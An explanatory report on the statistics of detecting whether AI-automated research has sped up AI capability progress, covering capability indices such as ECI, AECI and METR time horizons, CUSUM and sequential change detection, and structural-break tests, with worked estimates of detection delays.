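# How long it takes to confirm that AI is speeding up AI progress

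## What it takes to confirm a change in the speed of AI progress

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which the best AI models become more capable. Researchers estimate it by testing successive models, putting the results on a common scale and measuring the slope of a line fitted to the scores over time. AI systems now do part of AI research, which could make the line steeper. But estimating a new slope requires scores from several models released after the change. Until those exist, a real change is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

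In a hypothetical case, a capability score is at 150 and has been rising by 15 points a year, then the rate increases to 30. New models come out one, two, four and eight months after the change. Each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, so about 95% of measurements fall within 6 points of the true value.

| Months after the switch | Score at the old rate | Score at the new rate | Gap |
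|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151.25 | 152.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 152.5 | 155 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 155 | 160 | 5 |
| 8 | 160 | 170 | 10 |

For the first four months, the new line stays within 6 points of the old one. Even an analyst who knew the old line exactly and the date of the switch would detect the change slightly less than half the time by pooling the first three scores, using a conventional 5% significance test (one that gives a false signal 5% of the time when nothing has changed). With the fourth score, the test would usually detect it. Real analysts know neither the old line nor the date, so they have to wait longer.

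The numbers in this paragraph are invented but close to real ones. The AI company Anthropic keeps an index of its own models' capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with one choice of breakpoint, the index's growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. In September 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. That interval is 10.8 points wide, which is more than eight months of progress at 15 points a year.

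### Delays and false alarms

The *onset* is the date when the true rate of progress changes, which analysts can only estimate in hindsight. The *detection delay* is the time from the onset until a stated statistical rule signals a change. The rule has to be explicit because nobody can check the error rate of judgments made by eyeballing a chart. The *attribution delay* is the time from the onset until observers can credit the change to a cause, such as AI doing research. A *false alarm* is a signal when the rate has not changed. The *average run length* is the mean time before the rule gives a false alarm if the rate does not change.

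A rule that signals sooner also gives more false alarms. Suppose a rule signals whenever a score lands more than 3 points above the old line. In the example, the gap between the two lines reaches 3 points after 2.4 months. But luck alone puts about 16% of scores that far above an unchanged line, so the average run length is only about six releases, or nine months if a model comes out every six weeks. Raising the limit to 6 points increases the average run length to 44 releases, about five years, but the gap then takes 4.8 months to reach the limit.

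Better detection rules extract more information from the same scores. CUSUM, for example, adds up evidence across releases. But someone has to choose the threshold at which it signals a change, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a rule that detected a doubling of speed within two to three months also detected an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none.

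### Jumps, new slopes and rising slopes

Several kinds of change can put a score above the old line. A single advance may cause a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. A lasting increase in slope adds the same amount to the score's lead over the old line every month. If the slope keeps rising, the lead grows by more each month. The table below shows the lead in each case. In the rising-slope case, the slope starts at 15 points a year and increases by 7.5 points a year each month.

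| Months after the onset | One-off jump of 5 points | Slope goes from 15 to 30 | Slope keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

At four months, the jump, the steady new slope and the rising slope all give the same score. Until then, the two slopes never differ by more than 1.25 points, which is less than half the standard error. But the three imply very different future progress. The jump is a one-time gain worth four months of ordinary progress, while the rising slope reaches 75 points a year by month eight.

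Better measurement would help, but confirming a change also takes enough data points. A straight line fits any two points on different dates exactly, and a parabola fits any three, however noisy the points are, so these fits can't show how large the error is. The analyst usually also has to estimate when the change began from the same few points.

Even a longer record can fail to show what shape the change takes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to public data, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. That pair allows both a jump and a new slope. But on each measure, several curves that steepen continuously also did well,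 and Epoch could not determine a growth rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew a chart of Anthropic's index with different trend lines and found that a jump combined with a moderately steeper slope matched the points quite well.

### Testing once and monitoring

A researcher with a finished data set can test once whether the slope changed. If it did not, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Someone monitoring progress repeats the test with every new model, which raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%.

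If each test used entirely fresh data, ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests on a growing data set share most of their data, so the chance is lower. For evenly spaced tests on normally distributed measurements, it is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. Someone who keeps repeating the test on an unchanged process will eventually get a false alarm, so designers of monitoring rules quote an average run length instead of a significance level. Ho and colleagues call their own detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time.

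Searching for a breakpoint adds further tests that are easy to overlook. An analyst who picks the date where a chart bends most sharply, and then tests only that date, has in effect tested every date on the chart. A standard 5% threshold does not adjust for this search.

A break in the trend can also look different now than it would have at the time. Anthropic describes a check for this in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff recalculated the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. If so, the latest apparent break would have been much less interesting.

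### How the main scales work

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) comes from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model; Epoch AI's *Overview* puts their number at 41. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The ECI links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

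$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores respond to capability. This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and far above or below that level the benchmark hardly tells models apart. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

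The ECI has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under the formula, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Five points nearly triple the odds on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and raise them by half on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The scale therefore works like a logarithm of the odds, and analysts plot it on a linear axis. Ho and colleagues found that scores rose roughly in a straight line over time, although their method doesn't use release dates. A straight line is therefore a sensible baseline, but it is partly a product of the formula, and stretching the top of the scale would turn the same history into a curve.

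Anthropic's version, the *AECI*, applies the same kind of statistical model to different data, covering about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It can also include models Anthropic has not released. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal data to the public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. The AECI is also plotted on a linear axis. To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that advanced its own frontier, which leaves few data points. It then fits one line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which left a wide margin of error on its score, and that score determined whether the slope had changed.

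METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the *time horizon*, with 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR records how long skilled people take on the tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a sigmoid that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance is one half. For GPT-5 it is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

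Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic axis, where steady doubling gives a straight line. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. The slope of the line corresponds to a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year. Halving the doubling time doubles the slope, and the horizon then grows almost 11-fold in a year.

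Equal distances on this axis may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if models improved at a steady pace, their time horizons would rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, which would look like an acceleration.

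The errors are also largest for the newest models, because the test suite has few very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at seven months per doubling. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which also changed the slope of the trend. Errors that affect all models alike change the slope less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

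METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### Why automated research should bend the line

Automated AI research should make the slope of progress keep rising, because it creates a feedback loop. Better models do more of the research, which speeds up the arrival of still better models. A human discovery that helps once would more likely cause a single jump. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which this loop produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

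The loop is limited because good ideas get harder to find and researchers need computing power to try them at scale. Anthropic expects that, other things equal, doubling the rate of progress would take far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. A new loop may therefore show up as only a slight change in slope, which is the hardest kind to detect.

A rising slope would not prove that AI sped up progress, since extra staff, better tools and more computing power can also do so. Anthropic therefore treats its trend measure mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration. If overall progress has not sped up, AI has probably not sped it up. This inference holds only if enough time has passed for the test to detect an acceleration and nothing else, such as slower growth in computing power, was holding progress back over the same months.

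## The minimum delay of sequential tests and CUSUM monitoring

Statisticians have proved that no monitoring rule can reduce the delay in detecting a change below a certain minimum without giving more false alarms. For a doubling of the speed of AI progress, the minimum delay is about five months if measurement error is the only noise, and nine or ten months if progress itself is uneven. Both figures depend on illustrative inputs, and most realistic complications lengthen them.

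### Wald's sequential test

The theory began in the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald solved the simpler problem of choosing between two hypotheses using observations that arrive one at a time.

Suppose a model's score lies either on the old trend line or 4 points above it, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. A score 5 points above the line is then about 20 times as likely if the jump is real as if it isn't. This factor is the *likelihood ratio*. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so statisticians take logarithms and add them. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error $s$, a score $x$ points above the line adds

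$$\ell = \frac{\delta}{s^2}\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

to the evidence for a jump of $\delta$ points. With $\delta = 4$ and $s = 2$, this is simply $x - 2$. A score 2 points above the line favours neither hypothesis.

Wald's test keeps a running total of this evidence. It stops when the total reaches an upper limit, accepting the jump, or falls to a lower limit, rejecting it. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the limits are about +2.9 and −2.9. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). When each observation carries little evidence, Wald's test with 5% error rates needs on average about half as many observations as a test with a fixed sample size.

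But Wald's test assumes that the same hypothesis holds for the whole series, whereas AI progress may follow the old trend for an unknown number of releases and then depart from it.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge adapted the running total to this problem in 1954. His rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

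CUSUM signals a change when $S_n$ reaches an alarm limit $h$. The evidence $\ell_n$ is negative on average before the change, which keeps $S_n$ near zero, and positive on average afterward, which makes $S_n$ climb.

The table shows a short run with invented scores. The scores jump by 4 points between releases 4 and 5, and the alarm limit is 3.

| Release | Lead over the old line | Evidence (lead − 2) | CUSUM | Total without the reset |
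|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 (alarm) | −2.5 |

CUSUM signals at release 7, the third after the jump. The plain total is still negative at that point and would need about three more releases to reach the limit. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, explains that the reset is used because new evidence would otherwise first have to cancel the negative total from before the change. The analyst also doesn't have to guess when the change began, because at every release $S_n$ equals the total from whichever starting date gives the strongest evidence of a change.

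With a limit of 3, this rule has an average run length of about 94 releases, or nearly 16 years at six releases a year. After a 4-point jump, it signals at the second or third release (2.2 on average, starting from zero).

The 3-point and 6-point rules in the previous section use only the latest score. Quality engineers call such a rule a Shewhart chart. A CUSUM also uses earlier scores, which helps mainly when the change is small. With the same run length, a Shewhart chart takes 2.6 releases to detect a 4-point jump, only slightly longer than a CUSUM. For a 2-point jump it takes about ten releases, while a CUSUM designed for that size takes about six.

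*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an even smaller change, in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. The change is invisible on a plot of the data, but CUSUM with an alarm limit of 2 detected it 60 observations after it occurred. A limit of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

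### Limits on any method

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how good a rule can be. Take every rule with an average run length of at least $A$ observations. Which has the shortest delay? Lorden counted the delay in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the least convenient date and after the least helpful scores. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero at the onset. As $A$ grows, the shortest possible delay approaches

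$$\frac{\ln A}{I}$$

observations, where $I$ is the information per observation, defined as the average of $\ell$ after the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes arbitrarily close to this limit when false alarms are rare enough. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any run length. Both results assume independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known.

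For a jump of $\delta$ points, $I = \delta^2/(2s^2)$. For the 4-point jump in the example, this is 2 per release, so the formula gives a delay of $\ln 94 / 2 = 2.3$ releases, close to the actual 2.2. It is less accurate for the 2-point jump, giving nine releases when CUSUM needs only about six, because it becomes exact only for very long run lengths. The formula is more reliable as a guide to which factors matter most. It implies that making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about one release to the delay for a 4-point jump, while halving the jump quadruples the delay.

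### Expecting a change

Lorden's limit treats the onset as unknown. Earlier, in 1963, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version in which the analyst assumes a fixed chance that the change happens before each release. According to Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Shiryaev showed that the best rule is to signal as soon as the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed level.

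Before each release, the analyst raises this probability to allow for the chance that the change has just happened. After seeing the new score, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Applied to the seven scores in the table, an analyst who expects a 5% chance of change per release puts the probability at 40% after release 5, 31% after release 6 and 95% after release 7. A second analyst, who expects a 20% chance, gets 76%, 72% and 99%. If both signal a change when the probability reaches 75%, the second does so two releases earlier.

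When false alarms are rare, as Xie and colleagues report, the average delay under Shiryaev's rule is about

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{I + d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the alarm comes before the change, and $d$ measures how strongly the analyst expects a change. A 5% chance per release gives $d = 0.05$. With $\alpha$ at 1% and strong evidence, such as $I = 2$, that expectation hardly matters and cuts the delay from 2.3 releases to 2.2. With weak evidence, such as $I = 0.1$, it cuts the delay from 46 releases to 30.

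Prior expectations therefore matter most in the early months of a slope change, when each score provides little evidence. Someone who expects automated research to soon speed up AI progress has good reason to signal a change earlier than a sceptic would. But that earlier alarm is based partly on the expectation, so it won't persuade people who don't share that expectation.

### A steeper slope measured with error

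After a jump, each release carries equal information, but the lead from a steeper slope starts from nothing. If the slope increases by $D$ points a year, a score $t$ years after the onset leads the old line by $Dt$ on average, and its information is $(Dt)^2/(2s^2)$. With $L$ releases a year, the total information after $T$ years is approximately

$$\int_0^T L\,\frac{D^2t^2}{2s^2}\,dt = \frac{L D^2 T^3}{6 s^2}$$

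The rule can signal when this total reaches about $\ln A$. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, proved that this step is valid for slope changes: when information grows as a power of the number of observations, the minimum delay is the time the total takes to reach $\ln A$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \left(\frac{6 s^2 \ln A}{D^2 L}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year ($D = 15$), the standard error is 2 points, and six models come out each year. Allowing one false alarm in 20 years means allowing one in 120 releases, so $\ln A = 4.8$. Then $T^3 = 6 \times 4 \times 4.8 / (225 \times 6) = 0.085$, and $T$ is 0.44 years, or 5.3 months.

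The total can change only when a model is released. If the onset falls just after a release, the next three models arrive at two, four and six months and score 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old line. The expected total after each is 0.8, 3.9 and 10.9, so it passes the threshold of 4.8 at the third release, which contributes nearly two thirds of the final total. Chance variation in the scores could trigger the alarm at the second release or delay it to the fourth.

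The cube root limits how much extra data can help. Doubling the number of releases to twelve a year shortens the delay only from 5.3 months to 4.4. *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (Hüselitz, Li and Munk, 2025) found the same pattern in a different setting, where $n$ observations fill a fixed span of time. The best achievable error in dating a jump shrinks in proportion to $\ln n / n$, and for a change in slope it shrinks in proportion to the cube root of $\ln n / n$. Going from 100 observations to 1,000 would therefore cut the error by 85% for a jump and by 47% for a slope change.

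More precise tests shorten the delay more than extra releases do. Halving the standard error to 1 point would cut the delay to 3.3 months. Evaluators could do this by testing each model on four times as many questions, if the errors on different questions are independent.

### Progress that wanders

The calculation so far assumes that true capability follows a straight line and only the measurements are noisy. Real progress is less regular. If a laboratory finds a better training method earlier than usual, its later models keep the benefit, and the series stays above the old line even though the long-run rate has not changed.

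A *random walk* describes this kind of irregularity. Each month's progress is the average rate plus a random amount, and the random amounts accumulate. Suppose progress averages 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 5, so that the gain is between 10 and 20 points in about two years out of three. Suppose also that tests measure capability perfectly, so that the random variation in progress is the only noise.

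In continuous time, this is Brownian motion with a drift, for which CUSUM has exact formulas. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, derives them and shows that no other rule does better on Lorden's criterion. With $\sigma$ as the yearly standard deviation and $a = D/\sigma$, they are

$$\text{run length} = \frac{2}{a^2}\left(e^h - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{a^2}\left(h + e^{-h} - 1\right)$$

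both in years. For $D = 15$ and $\sigma = 5$, $a$ is 3 and $2/a^2$ is 0.222. A run length of 20 years requires $e^h - h - 1 = 90$, so the alarm limit is $h = 4.56$. The delay is then $0.222 \times 3.57 = 0.79$ years, or 9.5 months.

More frequent testing can't reduce this delay. Over an interval of $\Delta$ years, the steeper slope adds $D\Delta$ points, while the wandering has a variance of $\sigma^2\Delta$. The interval therefore contains $D^2\Delta/(2\sigma^2)$ units of information, an amount proportional to its length. A year contains 4.5 units whether evaluators divide it into six intervals or 365. Daily tests would trace the wandering in finer detail, but evaluators would still have to wait to learn whether it averages out. More frequent testing does reduce the effect of measurement error, because each test has its own error and the errors partly cancel.

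The table changes one input at a time. "Noise" means the standard error in the measurement-error column and the yearly standard deviation in the random-walk column.

| Inputs | Delay with measurement error only (months) | Delay with a random walk only (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Extra slope of 7.5 points a year | 8.4 | 24.8 |
| Extra slope of 30 points a year | 3.3 | 3.3 |
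| Noise 50% larger | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| One false alarm in 5 years | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| One false alarm in 100 years | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| Twelve releases a year | 4.4 | 9.5 |

The random-walk delay depends much more on the size of the speedup. If the speed of progress rises by half instead of doubling, the minimum delay exceeds two years. If it triples, the minimum delay is about three months under either assumption.

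The larger-noise row may be more realistic for measurement error, because Anthropic's interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 corresponds to a standard error of nearly 3. AI data probably contain both kinds of noise, which together cause a longer delay than either would alone.

Past scores can help distinguish measurement error from a random walk. If measurement error is the only noise, the change between two scores deviates from the trend no more over four years than over a month. In a random walk, the typical deviation doubles when the time between scores quadruples. But estimating how the deviation grows requires a long stretch of steady progress, and AI capability scores cover only a few years.

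### When the old trend is uncertain

Both calculations assume the old trend line is known. Mei (2006) notes in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* that most research on these methods makes the same assumption. But an analyst has to estimate the old line from the scores before the onset. An error in the estimated slope then looks like a change in speed, and the resulting error in the projected score grows every month.

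An approximate correction is simple. Suppose the old trend ran for $N$ years before the onset, and the delay would be $T_0$ years if the line were known. Estimating the line multiplies the information about the slope change by $(N/(N+T))^3$ in the measurement-error case and by $N/(N+T)$ in the random-walk case. Setting the reduced information equal to the amount the alarm requires gives the same result for both:

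$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_0} - \frac{1}{N}$$

| Years of data on the old trend | Delay with measurement error only (months) | Delay with a random walk only (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend known exactly | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 46 |

If $N$ is no longer than $T_0$, the equation has no solution and the change never becomes detectable, because there is too little data from the old trend to compare with the new one and waiting doesn't add any. Yakir and colleagues similarly note that their rule for an unknown old trend matches the minimum delay only if the change doesn't come too soon after monitoring starts, since a slope that changed at the beginning looks the same as one that never changed.

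A monitoring rule for AI can't always use a long history, because older scores may come from a period with a different slope. In an example from Hüselitz and colleagues, the detector estimates the old line from 500 observations, then signals a change in slope five observations after it begins. At six releases a year, collecting 500 observations would take about 83 years. Tests for a break at an unknown date also have to estimate the old line from the short history available.

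### When errors are correlated

The standard formulas also assume that errors are independent. Successive AI models are often tested on the same benchmarks, so a benchmark that happens to favour one model may favour the next. Several high scores in a row are then weaker evidence than they appear, and an analyst who treats them as independent will get more false alarms than planned unless they raise the alarm limit. If the overlap means that six scores a year carry only as much information as two independent ones, the cube-root formula gives a delay of seven months instead of 5.3.

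Errors that persist for several releases and then drift are a problem because they look like changes in speed, whereas an error that all models share equally leaves the slope unchanged.

Correlation can also make frequent testing less useful. *Optimal change point detection in Gaussian processes* (2015) examines a jump in a series of correlated observations. Its analysis suggests but does not prove that CUSUM may keep making errors no matter how many observations are taken within a fixed period. A likelihood-ratio test that models the correlation can do better, but only if the analyst knows the correlation.

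### When the size of the change is unknown

To calculate the evidence in CUSUM, the analyst must assume a size for the change, and may choose the wrong one. Suppose the rule is designed to detect an extra 15 points a year but the true increase is 7.5. This is halfway between no change and the assumed change, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis. The total then has no upward drift and reaches the limit only through random fluctuations. In the random-walk example this takes 28 months, compared with 25 for a rule designed for the right size. For smaller increases the drift is downward, and the delay rises steeply.

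Xie and colleagues describe two common remedies. A generalised likelihood-ratio rule calculates the evidence for every possible size of change and uses the largest value, while a mixture rule takes a weighted average over the sizes. Both can approach the minimum delay when false alarms are very rare. They also give noise more ways to resemble a change, so they need a higher alarm limit to keep the same run length.

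### When the change is gradual

A real acceleration might also build up over time. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends Lorden's limit to cases in which the information per observation changes after the onset. The limit is still the time it takes for the expected information to add up to the required total.

If the slope takes a year to rise steadily from 15 to 30 points a year, the score's lead grows with the square of time and the information with the fifth power. The delay is then 10.7 months with measurement error only, about double the delay for a sudden change, and roughly a year and a half in the random-walk case. These delays are counted from the first slight increase and would be shorter if counted from the middle of the rise.

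An acceleration that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if the information per observation shrinks as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations since the onset. The total information then grows so slowly that waiting longer hardly helps.

In a self-reinforcing acceleration, by contrast, each release provides more information than the one before. In an example from Liang and colleagues where the average grows exponentially, a stricter limit on false alarms adds very little delay. Most of the delay comes from the early period, when the lead is too small to measure. In the rising-slope case from the previous section, where the slope starts at 15 points a year and rises by 7.5 each month, the minimum delay with a standard error of 2 points is 5.2 months. That is almost the same as for a sudden doubling, but by then the slope has reached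 54 points a year.

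## Structural-break tests and regime-switching models near the end of the data

Economists have developed methods for finding changes in the trend of data such as GDP. *Structural-break tests* check for a lasting change in a parameter of the series, such as its growth rate. *Regime-switching models* represent the series as moving between hidden states, such as slow and fast growth, and estimate the probability of each. Both work best when a change falls in the middle of a long series, so they are less suited to detecting a new speedup in AI progress, which would fall at the end of a short one.

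The examples in this section reuse the random-walk case from the previous section. A model comes out every two months, and progress averages 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 5. The gain from one release to the next averages 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.04. If progress doubles in speed, the average gain rises to 5 points. Working with gains turns a change in slope into a change in average, which suits these tests because their published tables assume data without a trend.

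### Testing a known date

Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. The analyst fits one average to the whole series, then fits separate averages before and after the suspected date, and checks how much the split improves the fit. If $S_0$ is the sum of squared errors without the split and $S_1$ the sum with it, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/k}{S_1/(n-m)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of parameters that may change (here one) and $m$ is the number estimated in total (here two). In a long series with no break, $F$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. That is the same as requiring the two averages to differ by 1.96 standard errors.

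Suppose the analyst has 24 gains at the old rate, covering four years. Three gains at the doubled rate then produce an expected difference of 2.0 standard errors, so the test has about an even chance of finding the change after six months. This is quicker than the 9.5-month minimum for a monitoring rule because the analyst runs the test only once and already knows the date of the possible change. That date must come from outside the data, such as the day a company gave its researchers a much better AI system, and not from where the chart seems to bend.

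### Searching for the date

When the date is unknown, the analyst can calculate $F$ for every possible date and keep the largest value. This is the *sup-F test*, whose theory Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. The largest of many values is often high by luck, so the threshold has to rise. If the analyst kept the threshold at 3.84 and searched the middle 70% of a long series with no break, the test would still find one about 43% of the time.

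A corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives 8.68 as the correct threshold for that search. The averages must therefore differ by 2.95 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the example, the analyst would need seven or eight gains at the new rate for an even chance of detection, so not knowing the break date lengthens the wait from six months to about 15 months.

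Analysts usually search for a break only in the middle 70% of the data, leaving out 15% at each end, a practice called *trimming*. A break date near the end leaves only one or two observations to estimate the new average from, so the estimate is erratic. Without trimming, no finite threshold would control false alarms in a long series.

In a four-year series, trimming stops the test from placing a break in the last seven months. The test still uses the scores from those months, but it has to combine them with older ones. With 24 gains, the latest break it can consider has four gains after it. If progress doubled four months ago, two of those four gains are at the old rate, so the apparent speedup is half the real one.

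Trimming only 5% from each end extends the search to within ten weeks of the end of the data and raises the threshold only modestly, to 9.71. The bigger problem is that the thresholds come from theory for long series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples and gives an example with about 50 years of quarterly US GDP data, a much longer series than those for AI capabilities. The standard theory put the probability of so large a statistic without a break at 0.8%. When Hansen simulated the test on artificial data with no break, the probability was 10.6%, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

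Even in a long series, the test often misses a break near the end. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated series of 200 observations whose average rose by 0.8 standard deviations. A close variant of the sup-F test found the break 99.8% of the time when it came 60% of the way through the series, but only 46.9% of the time when it came 90% of the way through, with 20 observations still to come.

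### Several breaks and uncertain dates

A series may contain an older break, which would distort the estimate of the old rate. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published methods for finding several breaks. One version compares every combination of dates and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. Hansen notes that a direct search for three breaks would require a number of regressions proportional to the cube of the series length, and that Bai and Perron's algorithm needs a number proportional only to the square, however many breaks there are. A simpler version finds one break, splits the series there and tests each part again.

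To find the latest speedup, an analyst would keep splitting the most recent segment of the series, leaving less data each time. In the example, a break two years ago leaves 12 gains, and the analyst has to estimate both an old and a new rate from those in the next test.

Finding a break is also easier than dating it. Hansen's best estimate for the date of the possible break in US GDP growth is late 1980. A standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a method designed for small breaks gives one from 1981 to 2011. An analyst could therefore be confident that AI progress had sped up without knowing whether the change came before or after a particular model.

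### A test for the last few observations

In 2003, Andrews proposed a test for a change at the end of a series. The analyst takes a few recent observations, say three, and measures how far they are from the series average. The analyst then does the same for every three consecutive observations in the older data. If almost none of the older groups is as far from the average, the recent observations probably reflect a change.

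For the gains in the example, the statistic is the square of the sum of the three departures, divided by three. Comparing it with past runs avoids having to assume that errors are normally distributed, which matters because three observations are too few for errors to average out.

The method needs a fairly long history. A history of 24 gains contains 22 overlapping runs of three, and the newest run is significant at the 5% level only if no more than one of them matches it. Two years of history (12 gains) contain only ten runs, and the newest run would beat all ten by luck about one time in eleven, which is too often for a 5% test.

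With four years of history, the test detects a doubling in roughly six months, about as quickly as Chow's. But it is still meant to be used only once, with the number of recent observations fixed beforehand. More history doesn't guarantee detection, because the number of observations after the break stays small. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that such tests are not consistent, meaning that their chance of finding a real break doesn't approach 100% as the series grows.

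### Monitoring with a widening boundary

These are one-time tests, so repeating any of them after every release would eventually give a false alarm. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, trace this to the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a sum of random errors will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of its standard error.

Their alternative starts with a period in which the analyst assumes that nothing changed. After that, the analyst forecasts each new observation from all earlier ones and adds up the forecast errors. The rule signals when the sum crosses a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm at a chosen level $\alpha$. With $T$ observations in the initial period and $t$ in total, the boundary is

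$$\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{r\,\ln\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha^2}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{t}{T}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one error. In the example, $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ is $2.04 \times \sqrt{24}$, or 10 points. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the boundary is 24 points from zero when monitoring starts, 37 points after four years and 46 after eight.

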